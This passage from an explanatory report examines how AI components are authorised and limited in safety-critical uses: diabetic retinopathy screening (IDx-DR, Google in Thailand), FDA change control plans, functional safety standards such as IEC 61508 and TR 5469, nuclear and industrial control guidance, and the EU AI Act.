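| Not for glaucoma or other eye diseases | The trial wasn't designed to measure this. |

The Hospitalist adds that people who have had laser treatment, eye surgery or injections in the eye shouldn't use the system. The trial also excluded them, which was sensible because laser treatment leaves scars that the networks may not have learned to interpret.

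The warning about other diseases matters because a patient who hears that the eye test was fine might skip an examination that would have found something else. Eleven participants had an enlarged optic disc cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and IDx-DR cleared six of them. A specialist looking for retinopathy may notice such a sign by chance.

Staff can check most of these limits at the reception desk, since checking a date of birth, a diagnosis or a camera model takes less judgement than deciding whether rain counts as "light rain". The software can't check all of them, so if a patient forgets to mention an earlier diagnosis, the clinic may use the system outside its limits without anyone noticing.

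The evidence is also thin for some of the patients the authorisation covers. Only 12 of the 819 people with full results were Asian. Abràmoff and colleagues argue that bleeding and fatty deposits look the same in people of all ethnic groups, so detectors built for these signs should work equally well. This argument is sensible, but it can't replace results from a larger sample of Asian patients.

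Widening the limits has required new evidence or at least a new application. A 2022 version was for the same patients and camera but still went through FDA review, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*. The company later wanted to use a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture of each eye, with less contrast and a smaller view of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the new trial the company ran for this camera at eight practices in 2023. The FDA's authorisation of EyeArt, a rival system, likewise names the three cameras it may use.

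Clinics use IDx-DR in ordinary practice despite these narrow limits. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, cites the manufacturer's claim that more than 1,000 clinics use it. The manufacturer accepts liability for the system's results by contract, an unusual arrangement that gives it a good reason to keep clinics within the limits.

### Google's system in Thai clinics

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Google developed a neural network that grades diabetic retinopathy from photographs. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared it with human graders on 25,326 Thai images. All of these images were good enough to grade, so the test couldn't show what would happen to patients with unusable photographs.

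Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used the system. Clinics often lacked a properly darkened room, so pupils stayed small and photographs came out dark or blurred. The system rejected many of these, including some in which a person could have recognised the disease. The software ran on a distant server, so slow or broken internet connections delayed the results. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, which for some meant a long journey and a day without pay.

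This could happen without any fault in the neural network. Its designers had cautiously made it reject poor images, but they assumed it would be used in a room with good equipment and a fast connection. They could have found the problem before installing anything by making a few visits to clinics with a camera.

*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later and more careful study in Thailand, followed 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. Retina specialists checked every image as a safeguard. The system was right about sight-threatening disease in 94.7% of cases. It referred 31.5% of patients, but this figure also includes people with poor eyesight and people whose photographs it couldn't grade.

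### The price of refusing to answer

When the software can't read an eye, giving no result is usually safer than guessing. In the IDx-DR trial, 10 of the 33 people without a result (30%) had the disease, compared with 24% of those who got one, so it would have been wrong to treat unreadable eyes as healthy. Under the FDA's instructions, clinics should test such patients again or refer them at once. If all 33 went to a specialist, 183 of the 208 people with the disease would reach one, up from 173.

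The low rate of refusals also depended on repeat photographs and eye drops. About 65% of participants needed only one set of photographs. Nearly a quarter needed eye drops, which can take half an hour to work and blur the patient's vision for a while. A clinic that skipped the drops would have far more refusals than the trial's 4%.

The number of people referred because of refusals grows with the number screened. Fudzilla reports that Thailand wants to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year, which is 2.7 million people. Each percentage point of refusals would send 27,000 of them to a specialist. Even a 4% refusal rate would send 108,000 people a year, or 540 for each retinal specialist in the country, and many of these people would have healthy eyes.

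Refusing to grade a poor photograph protects patients only if they then see a specialist. Suppose the system refuses 100 people, 30 of whom have the disease, and only half of the 100 make the journey. About 15 people with the disease then reach a specialist. Now suppose the system had graded the poor photographs anyway and recognised 18 of the 30. If nine in ten people go when told they have the disease, about 16 of those 18 reach a specialist, and few others have to travel. With these invented numbers, slightly fewer patients with the disease reach a specialist when the system refuses.

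This doesn't justify letting software guess, because the 12 people it missed would have left falsely reassured, and the result depends entirely on how many patients make the journey. But a designer who lets software refuse a photograph has to plan what happens next and count the patients who drop out. Thai clinics could have sent rejected photographs to a specialist electronically before sending the patient by bus. A darker room would have been better still, because it reduces refusals without accepting worse images.

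### Updates that the FDA approves in advance

When a company improves its network, its existing evidence is about the old version, a problem similar to the one Waymo faces with its software releases. In 2018, IDx agreed on a protocol with the FDA that allowed the company to make changes up to a specified size without applying again.

A predetermined change control plan goes further. It allows a company to make changes that would otherwise need a new application, provided that the FDA has approved the plan beforehand. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA finalised its guidance on them for AI-enabled devices two years later. A plan has three parts, which an eye-screening company that wanted its system to accept darker photographs might fill in like this:

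- **Description of the changes.** The company will retrain the image check to accept photographs down to a stated brightness. Patients, camera and disease stay the same.
- **Modification protocol.** It will test the new version on photographs from at least ten clinics that supplied no training data. It may release the version only if sensitivity and specificity stay above fixed limits, and must otherwise keep the old one.
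- **Impact assessment.** Fewer patients will have to travel, but the system may miss more disease in dark images, so the company will report results for these separately.

The test has to cover the whole system, although only the image check is new, because the disease detectors would receive dark photographs that the old check had filtered out. Waymo's failures with school buses had a similar cause.

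Fixing the pass mark in advance is the best feature of these plans, because a company that has already spent a year on an update will be tempted to accept a slightly worse result. The plans are weaker against a company that tries many versions on the same test images until one passes. To guard against this, the protocol needs fresh images for each release or a stricter limit. A plan also can't change a device's purpose, so a company couldn't use one to turn an eye-screening system into a glaucoma test.

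Local adjustment is harder to control because each health system that adapts Epic's second version to its own patients ends up with a slightly different model. So 95 organisations may have 95 models, of which the 2026 studies tested five. A plan could require every site to pass the same test before it switches on its version. No such requirement applies to Epic's model, which the company brought to market without FDA authorisation. US law exempts some software that only advises clinicians, provided they can check the basis for its advice, but it is debatable whether a nurse can do this with a score between 0 and 100.

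### What recalls and injury reports can show

After a device goes on sale, the FDA learns of problems mainly from recalls and from reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions. Manufacturers must submit these reports, hospitals must submit some of them, and anyone else may. The reports are a good way to learn that a particular fault exists. If three hospitals report that a new software version attaches results to the wrong patient, engineers can reproduce and correct the error without any statistical analysis.

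They are much worse at showing how often AI harms patients. A report records that a device was in use when something went wrong, but the device may not have caused it. A recall of an "AI-enabled" scanner may concern its power supply or a loose cable, while the neural network works correctly. The reports also don't include how many patients the device served without trouble. A product with 50 reports may be safer than one with five if a hundred times as many hospitals use it.

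The errors most typical of a neural network are also the least likely to be reported. In the IDx-DR trial, 25 of the 581 people whom the system cleared (4.3%) had the disease. At that rate, 100,000 negative results would include about 4,300 people who should have seen a specialist. Few of these errors would be reported, because the patient feels well, and when a test a year later finds retinopathy, the doctor will naturally assume that it is new. One would therefore expect no injury reports whether 4% or 10% of the people cleared had the disease.

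The same difficulty is more serious with the sepsis model. In the 2021 study, the model gave no alert for two-thirds of sepsis cases. If one of those patients died, the record would list sepsis as the cause, and probably nobody would check what the software had calculated. Even a reviewer who did check would have to judge whether an alert would have led to earlier treatment, and whether that treatment would have worked.

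To establish the cause in a single case, investigators need the input, the software version, the output, and what the clinician saw and did next. The investigators in Tempe had this kind of record for every fraction of a second before the crash. Hospitals could store the same information for each alert or screening result at little cost, and it would help with the cases that somebody notices. Hospitals can find the unnoticed cases only by looking for them, for example by having specialists examine a random sample of the patients the system has cleared.

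## Nuclear plants, industrial control and the rules on using AI at all

Nuclear and chemical plants have been more reluctant to rely on learned components than the hospitals that adopted the Epic Sepsis Model. Their engineers may let a neural network advise the staff, but they usually keep it out of the systems that shut the plant down. Most of their reasons are technical, though people also cite a line in a 2010 standard that applies more narrowly than they tend to think.

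### "Not recommended" above SIL 1

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, rates software techniques at each safety integrity level (SIL). The 2010 edition rates one technique, "artificial intelligence – fault correction", as neutral at SIL 1 and not recommended at SIL 2 to 4. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, presents this as advice against any use of AI above SIL 1.

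The row covers only AI that corrects faults, such as software that detects a failed sensor and finds a way to keep operating without it. It doesn't mention networks that estimate a temperature or determine when to close a valve. A developer may still use a technique marked "not recommended" after justifying it to the assessor.

The narrow wording doesn't help developers of neural networks much, however, because the rest of the standard still requires a written specification.

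### Sorting AI by its role and by the available methods

In 2024 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety. Its text is available as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report offers guidance but sets no requirements. It first sorts uses of AI by their role in a safety function. The examples below come from an imaginary reactor.

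| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | part of the safety system, can make decisions | shuts the reactor down |
| A2 | part of the safety system, makes no decisions | reports that a safety sensor is drifting |
| B1 | used only in development, for a function that can make decisions | writes the shutdown program |
| B2 | used only in development, makes no decisions | suggests extra test cases |
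| C | outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | changes how often the reactor needs to shut down |
| D | outside the safety function and unable to affect it | searches old manuals on a separate computer |

The second question is how far engineers can assure the technology:

- **Class I:** existing safety standards are enough.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that close the gap.
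- **Class III:** nobody knows of methods that would close it.

One system can contain parts from several classes. The code that multiplies a network's numbers is ordinary software and can be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III.

At level D, engineers can use any class of AI, and it may keep learning while in use. At every other level, it may learn only during development. Class II technology at those levels also needs extra measures suited to its role, and TR 5469 offers no adequate measures for Class III. These restrictions apply even at level C, which covers advice.

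### A worn pump and a reactor shutdown

Suppose a neural network estimates bearing wear in a reactor's coolant pump from the pump's vibration, temperature and motor current. A maintenance engineer uses the estimate to decide when to replace the bearings. A separate, conventional system shuts the reactor down ("trips" it) if the pump fails.

The network has no connection to the trip system, but it can still change how often that system is needed, because maintenance affects how often pumps fail and each failure calls on the trip system. TR 5469 gives AI that changes this demand rate as its example of level C, so the network seems to belong there rather than at level D. Suppose, for illustration, that the pump fails once in ten years and the trip system fails on one call in 2,000, which is within SIL 3. An unprotected pump failure then occurs once in 10 × 2,000 = 20,000 years.

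| Arrangement | Pump failures | Unprotected failure |
|---|---|---|
| No network | one in 10 years | one in 20,000 years |
| Network finds half the worn bearings in time | one in 20 years | one in 40,000 years |
| Staff cut inspections, network misses wear | one in 5 years | one in 10,000 years |
| Network replaces the trip system and misses one failure in 100 | one in 10 years | one in 1,000 years |

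A network that only gives advice halves the safety margin if it performs badly, while a similar network that controls the trip could reduce it twentyfold. The plant can also prevent most of the harm in the third row by letting the network add inspections but never cancel one. A missed warning then leaves the plant roughly where it would have been without the network, and a false warning leads to an unnecessary inspection. This works only if staff inspect just as carefully when the network has reported no wear.

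Even a network that only gives advice should be tested for what it has learned. The National Academies describe an image classifier that was supposed to distinguish bears from dogs but relied on snow in the background. A network that monitors pumps could similarly learn to associate worn bearings with one plant if most of the worn examples came from there. Engineers can look for such shortcuts by changing an input that shouldn't matter and checking whether the output changes.

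The trip network needs much stronger evidence, but reactors seldom have serious emergencies, so most of its training data would have to come from simulations. A network can do well in simulations and badly in a real plant, a form of distribution shift that the National Academies call "sim-to-real".

### Writing a limit for the network

Engineers can sometimes specify what a network must achieve without specifying how. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) proposes starting from the conditions that are safe for the whole system and working backwards through the controller to work out how accurate the network must be.

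For example, suppose a network estimates the temperature in the hottest part of the fuel, where no sensor can survive. The invented plant has these properties:

1. The fuel must stay below 1,000°C.
2. The temperature can rise by 20 degrees a second.
3. After a trip, it takes two seconds to stop rising, which adds up to 40 degrees.
4. The controller trips the reactor when the estimate reaches 900°C.

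If the estimate is *e* degrees too low, the true temperature at the trip is 900 + *e*, and it peaks at 940 + *e*. The fuel stays below its limit only if *e* is less than 60. The written requirement is therefore that the network must never underestimate the temperature by 60 degrees or more.

This is much better than an average accuracy, because it identifies the errors that matter. An overestimate of 60 degrees would cause a needless shutdown but wouldn't damage the fuel. Proving that the network always meets the requirement is still difficult. For a network with a handful of inputs, engineers might use the methods developed for ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, which would make a good case for Class II. They would also need a trustworthy model of the fuel, since a proof about the network can't correct a mistake in the physics.

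A camera that looks for people near an industrial robot is harder to classify. TR 5469 points out that "detect all pedestrians" doesn't specify who counts as a pedestrian, for instance whether someone in a wheelchair does. It also describes standards for person detection that break the task into measurable parts, such as how many pixels or measurement points must return a value within a given tolerance. Such requirements apply whatever software does the detecting, but they test the sensor more than a network's ability to recognise a person lying down.

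### The new edition of IEC 61508

The 61508 Association expects the complete new edition of IEC 61508 in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*. National committees voted on a draft of the software part in spring 2025, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025). The final draft of that part entered the approval process in June 2026. Voting on the final draft of the first part, which contains the general requirements, closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026).

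The draft takes its approach to AI from TR 5469. BSI, the British standards body, published the draft scope of the first part for comment in *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. That scope covers Class I software, but it covers Class II only in combination with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. It doesn't cover Class III software, although engineers may still assign a SIL to the hardware that runs it. The draft scope of the software part mentions Classes II and III, but the sentence is garbled, so it's unclear whether the standard applies to them (BSI).

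Much therefore depends on TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and worked examples. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, work on the requirements became an official project in May 2024. The examples were still a committee draft when a round of voting closed in April 2026 (ISO/IEC). If the new IEC 61508 comes out first, it will refer developers of Class II systems to an unfinished document.

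The old row on fault correction is also under review. Replacing it would remove a misunderstanding, but developers would gain more from agreed examples of sufficient evidence. A company that invents its own extra methods has to persuade an assessor who may never have seen them.

### What nuclear regulators ask

In September 2024 the nuclear regulators of the United States, Britain and Canada published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They suggest judging an AI system by the consequences if it fails and by how much it does without a person. A network that moves control rods scores high on both, while a document search tool usually scores low. TR 5469 leaves the consequences out of its usage levels because the safety integrity level (SIL) already reflects them.

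The paper sets no binding requirements. It encourages developers to keep using established nuclear engineering principles and to plan for the AI's whole life, including monitoring and updates. In its 2023 strategic plan for AI, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had already described four levels of autonomy, ranging from giving people information to acting without human intervention. In October 2024, a contractor's study for the NRC examined where existing rules and guides might not fit AI. None of these documents approves a network for shutting down a reactor.

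IEC 61513, which covers instrumentation and control in nuclear plants, has a new edition that applies to new plants and to upgrades of old ones. Developers may follow a different life cycle from the one it illustrates if they meet its requirements (IEC, 2026). This could allow a process built around data, but developers would still lack evidence about what a network will do.

Nuclear plants mostly use AI for work that people then check. At Diablo Canyon in California, the operator introduced a generative AI tool that helps staff find information in the plant's huge collection of technical documents. Other plants have used machine learning to sort reports of equipment problems so the important ones reach the right people sooner.

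These uses are sensible places to start, but the usage level depends on what staff do with the answer. If a search tool misses the latest version of a procedure and a technician follows the old one, the tool has affected the plant. Showing the original page with its date and revision number is an easy precaution. A tool that sorts problem reports is harder to check, because staff may never look at a report it wrongly marks as trivial. The plant would have to review a random sample of the reports marked as trivial, much as a hospital should re-examine some patients cleared by eye-screening software.

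### Language models in industrial control

Operational technology is equipment that monitors and controls physical processes, such as the pumps in a waterworks or the breakers in a power grid. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and partner agencies in other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies tell operators to understand the AI, consider whether they need it for the task, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely.

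They are firmest about large language models, the kind of network behind chatbots, which they say almost certainly shouldn't make safety decisions in operational technology. A language model can produce a fluent but wrong instruction, and it may give different answers to the same question. Its input can be any text, so engineers can't specify a range for it as they can for a temperature.

The guidance still allows language models to summarise maintenance records or help staff write reports. Preferably, the plant should send data out to the AI without giving it a standing connection back into the control network. A one-way link is an unusually good limit because it holds however the model behaves. But it can't stop a person from typing the model's suggestion into the controls, so the plant also needs rules about who may act on an answer and what they must check first.

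The agencies also warn that operators who rely on AI may lose their manual skills. A plant that counts on people as its fallback therefore has to let them practise. Otherwise their skills weaken in the years when nobody needs them, as the attention of Uber's operator and many Tesla drivers did.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, a 2024 law, allows AI in critical infrastructure but classes a system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. According to the Act's introduction, such components directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but the infrastructure can function without them. The introduction lists systems that monitor water pressure as an example and excludes components used only for cybersecurity.

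A network that trips a power reactor would probably qualify. The pump adviser is borderline because it protects people only through the maintenance staff's decisions. Under a separate rule, AI in products such as machinery can also be high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs an outside assessment under other EU laws.

The supplier of a high-risk system must state the system's intended purpose and assess the risks of both that use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. For the pump adviser, an obvious misuse would be a manager cancelling inspections to save money because the network reports no wear. The supplier would have to address this in the design, or at least in the instructions, though Tesla's experience suggests that relying on instructions alone would be a poor choice.

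These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022), written before the Act was final, argues that the law could benefit the environment by allowing AI in safety-related industries that had previously forbidden it. Better control of energy systems is a real benefit, but legal permission doesn't make a Class III network easier to assure, and a plant that follows IEC 61508 still needs an assessor to accept its evidence.

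### The case for keeping networks out

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy pilot who has advised NHTSA, is among the best-known critics of AI in safety-critical roles. In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023), she argues that a neural network's statistical guesses cannot replace judgement under uncertainty. She also warns that such networks fail in ways that are hard to predict, and that automation replaces some mistakes by operators with mistakes by the people who write the software. Her examples include cars that brake hard for obstacles that don't exist.

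The National Academies similarly find that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, because training favours common cases at the expense of rare ones, which safety functions mainly exist to handle.

Excluding neural networks also sacrifices little where engineers can measure the hazard directly. A conventional program can compare a pressure reading with a limit, and people can read its code. A neural network would add complexity without doing the job any better.

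Parts of this argument have good replies. A network that estimates a temperature within a known margin doesn't need human judgement, and the people it would replace make mistakes too. Some hazards are also hard to measure simply. If the only way to detect a person behind a robot is to interpret a camera image, excluding networks means relying on a fence, a slower robot or a worker's attention. A fence is often the best answer, but it doesn't work where people and machines have to share a space.

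The National Academies don't propose to exclude networks permanently either. They want developers to set an accuracy target for each scenario, with stricter targets where an error would do more harm, and to collect enough data to meet it. A separate team should collect its own data to check the result. This approach covers only the emergencies that someone has anticipated.

### An independent safety function

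A second position is to let the network run the process while a conventional safety system stands by. The usual safety system in a process plant has a sensor, a programmable controller and a valve or switch that brings the process to a safe state, as slides from an industry event (ISA, 2024) show. If the network drives the pressure too high, the safety system closes the valve regardless of the cause.

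This is the same idea as the monitors on the camera-guided taxiing aircraft. It suits industrial plants better because a few measurements are often enough to define the danger, and stopping the plant is usually safe.

Even when the safety system is independent of the network, the risk of an unprotected event depends on how often the network triggers it. Suppose a conventional controller lets the pressure reach the trip limit once in ten years, and a network that runs closer to the limit does so once a month. If the trip fails on one call in 2,000, the expected interval between unprotected events falls from 20,000 years to about 167. At that frequency, the trip's SIL target would also have to be expressed as an hourly failure rate. Engineers therefore have to limit how often the network may trigger the safety system, and remove the network if it exceeds that limit.

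TR 5469 also allows a second network as a monitor, but advises considering differences in the training data as well as in the software. Two networks trained on the same simulations can both miss an emergency that the simulations left out.

The National Academies explain that networks learn only the features they need for their training task, so a learned monitor may also miss a new kind of object that differs in some other way. They add that nobody can check before deployment whether the unfamiliar examples used in testing resemble those the system will meet. A pressure gauge does not have this problem, though it can fail in other ways.

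Rueß and Burton think a separate safe channel suits only a fairly small class of systems. Their main example of a system outside that class is a car's automatic emergency brake, which has to recognise the obstacle itself and acts too quickly for a human to take over. Perception is then part of the safety function, and a simpler channel may not be able to perform it. They are probably right about cars and mobile robots, but many plants belong to the class that a separate safe channel suits.

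### Letting the evidence decide

The third position is that engineers should use a network wherever good evidence shows that it lowers risk, even inside the safety function. This is the most attractive principle, because being able to read a conventional system's code does not help the people it harms. The difficulty is the amount of evidence needed at the higher levels.

For a function that a plant calls on less than once a year, engineers could present the network with simulated emergencies and count its failures. If there are none, the number needed for 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the permitted probability of failure:

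| SIL | Failure probability must be below | Emergencies needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | about 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

A computer can simulate 30,000 emergencies quickly, so reaching these numbers seems much easier than driving the distances needed to measure a driverless car's death rate. But the simulated emergencies must be independent of each other and occur in about the same proportions as real ones. Engineers may learn little from 30,000 versions of one burst pipe about how the network would handle a fire in the cable room. If the simulator leaves out emergencies that the network can't handle, and these make up even one in 1,000 real emergencies, the function can't reach SIL 4, however many simulated tests it passes.

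Passing the tests wouldn't be enough to earn a SIL, because the standard also sets rules for how people must work. Judging by the table, though, a plant may be able to collect enough varied and realistic tests at SIL 1, and perhaps SIL 2, to justify a network that does something no simple device can. At SIL 3 and 4, the result depends more on the simulator than on the number of tests, unless the network has so few inputs that engineers can prove its behaviour.

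For most plants, the second position is the best choice today. Operators get better control and earlier warnings, and engineers can still inspect the last line of defence. A reasonable next step is to keep the conventional trip working and add a network that can only trigger additional shutdowns. If engineers have properly separated the two, the network can't prevent a necessary shutdown, but each false alarm stops the plant and may stress its equipment. The operator can first run the network silently, as Mass General Brigham did with its sepsis model, and count how often it would have shut the plant down unnecessarily.
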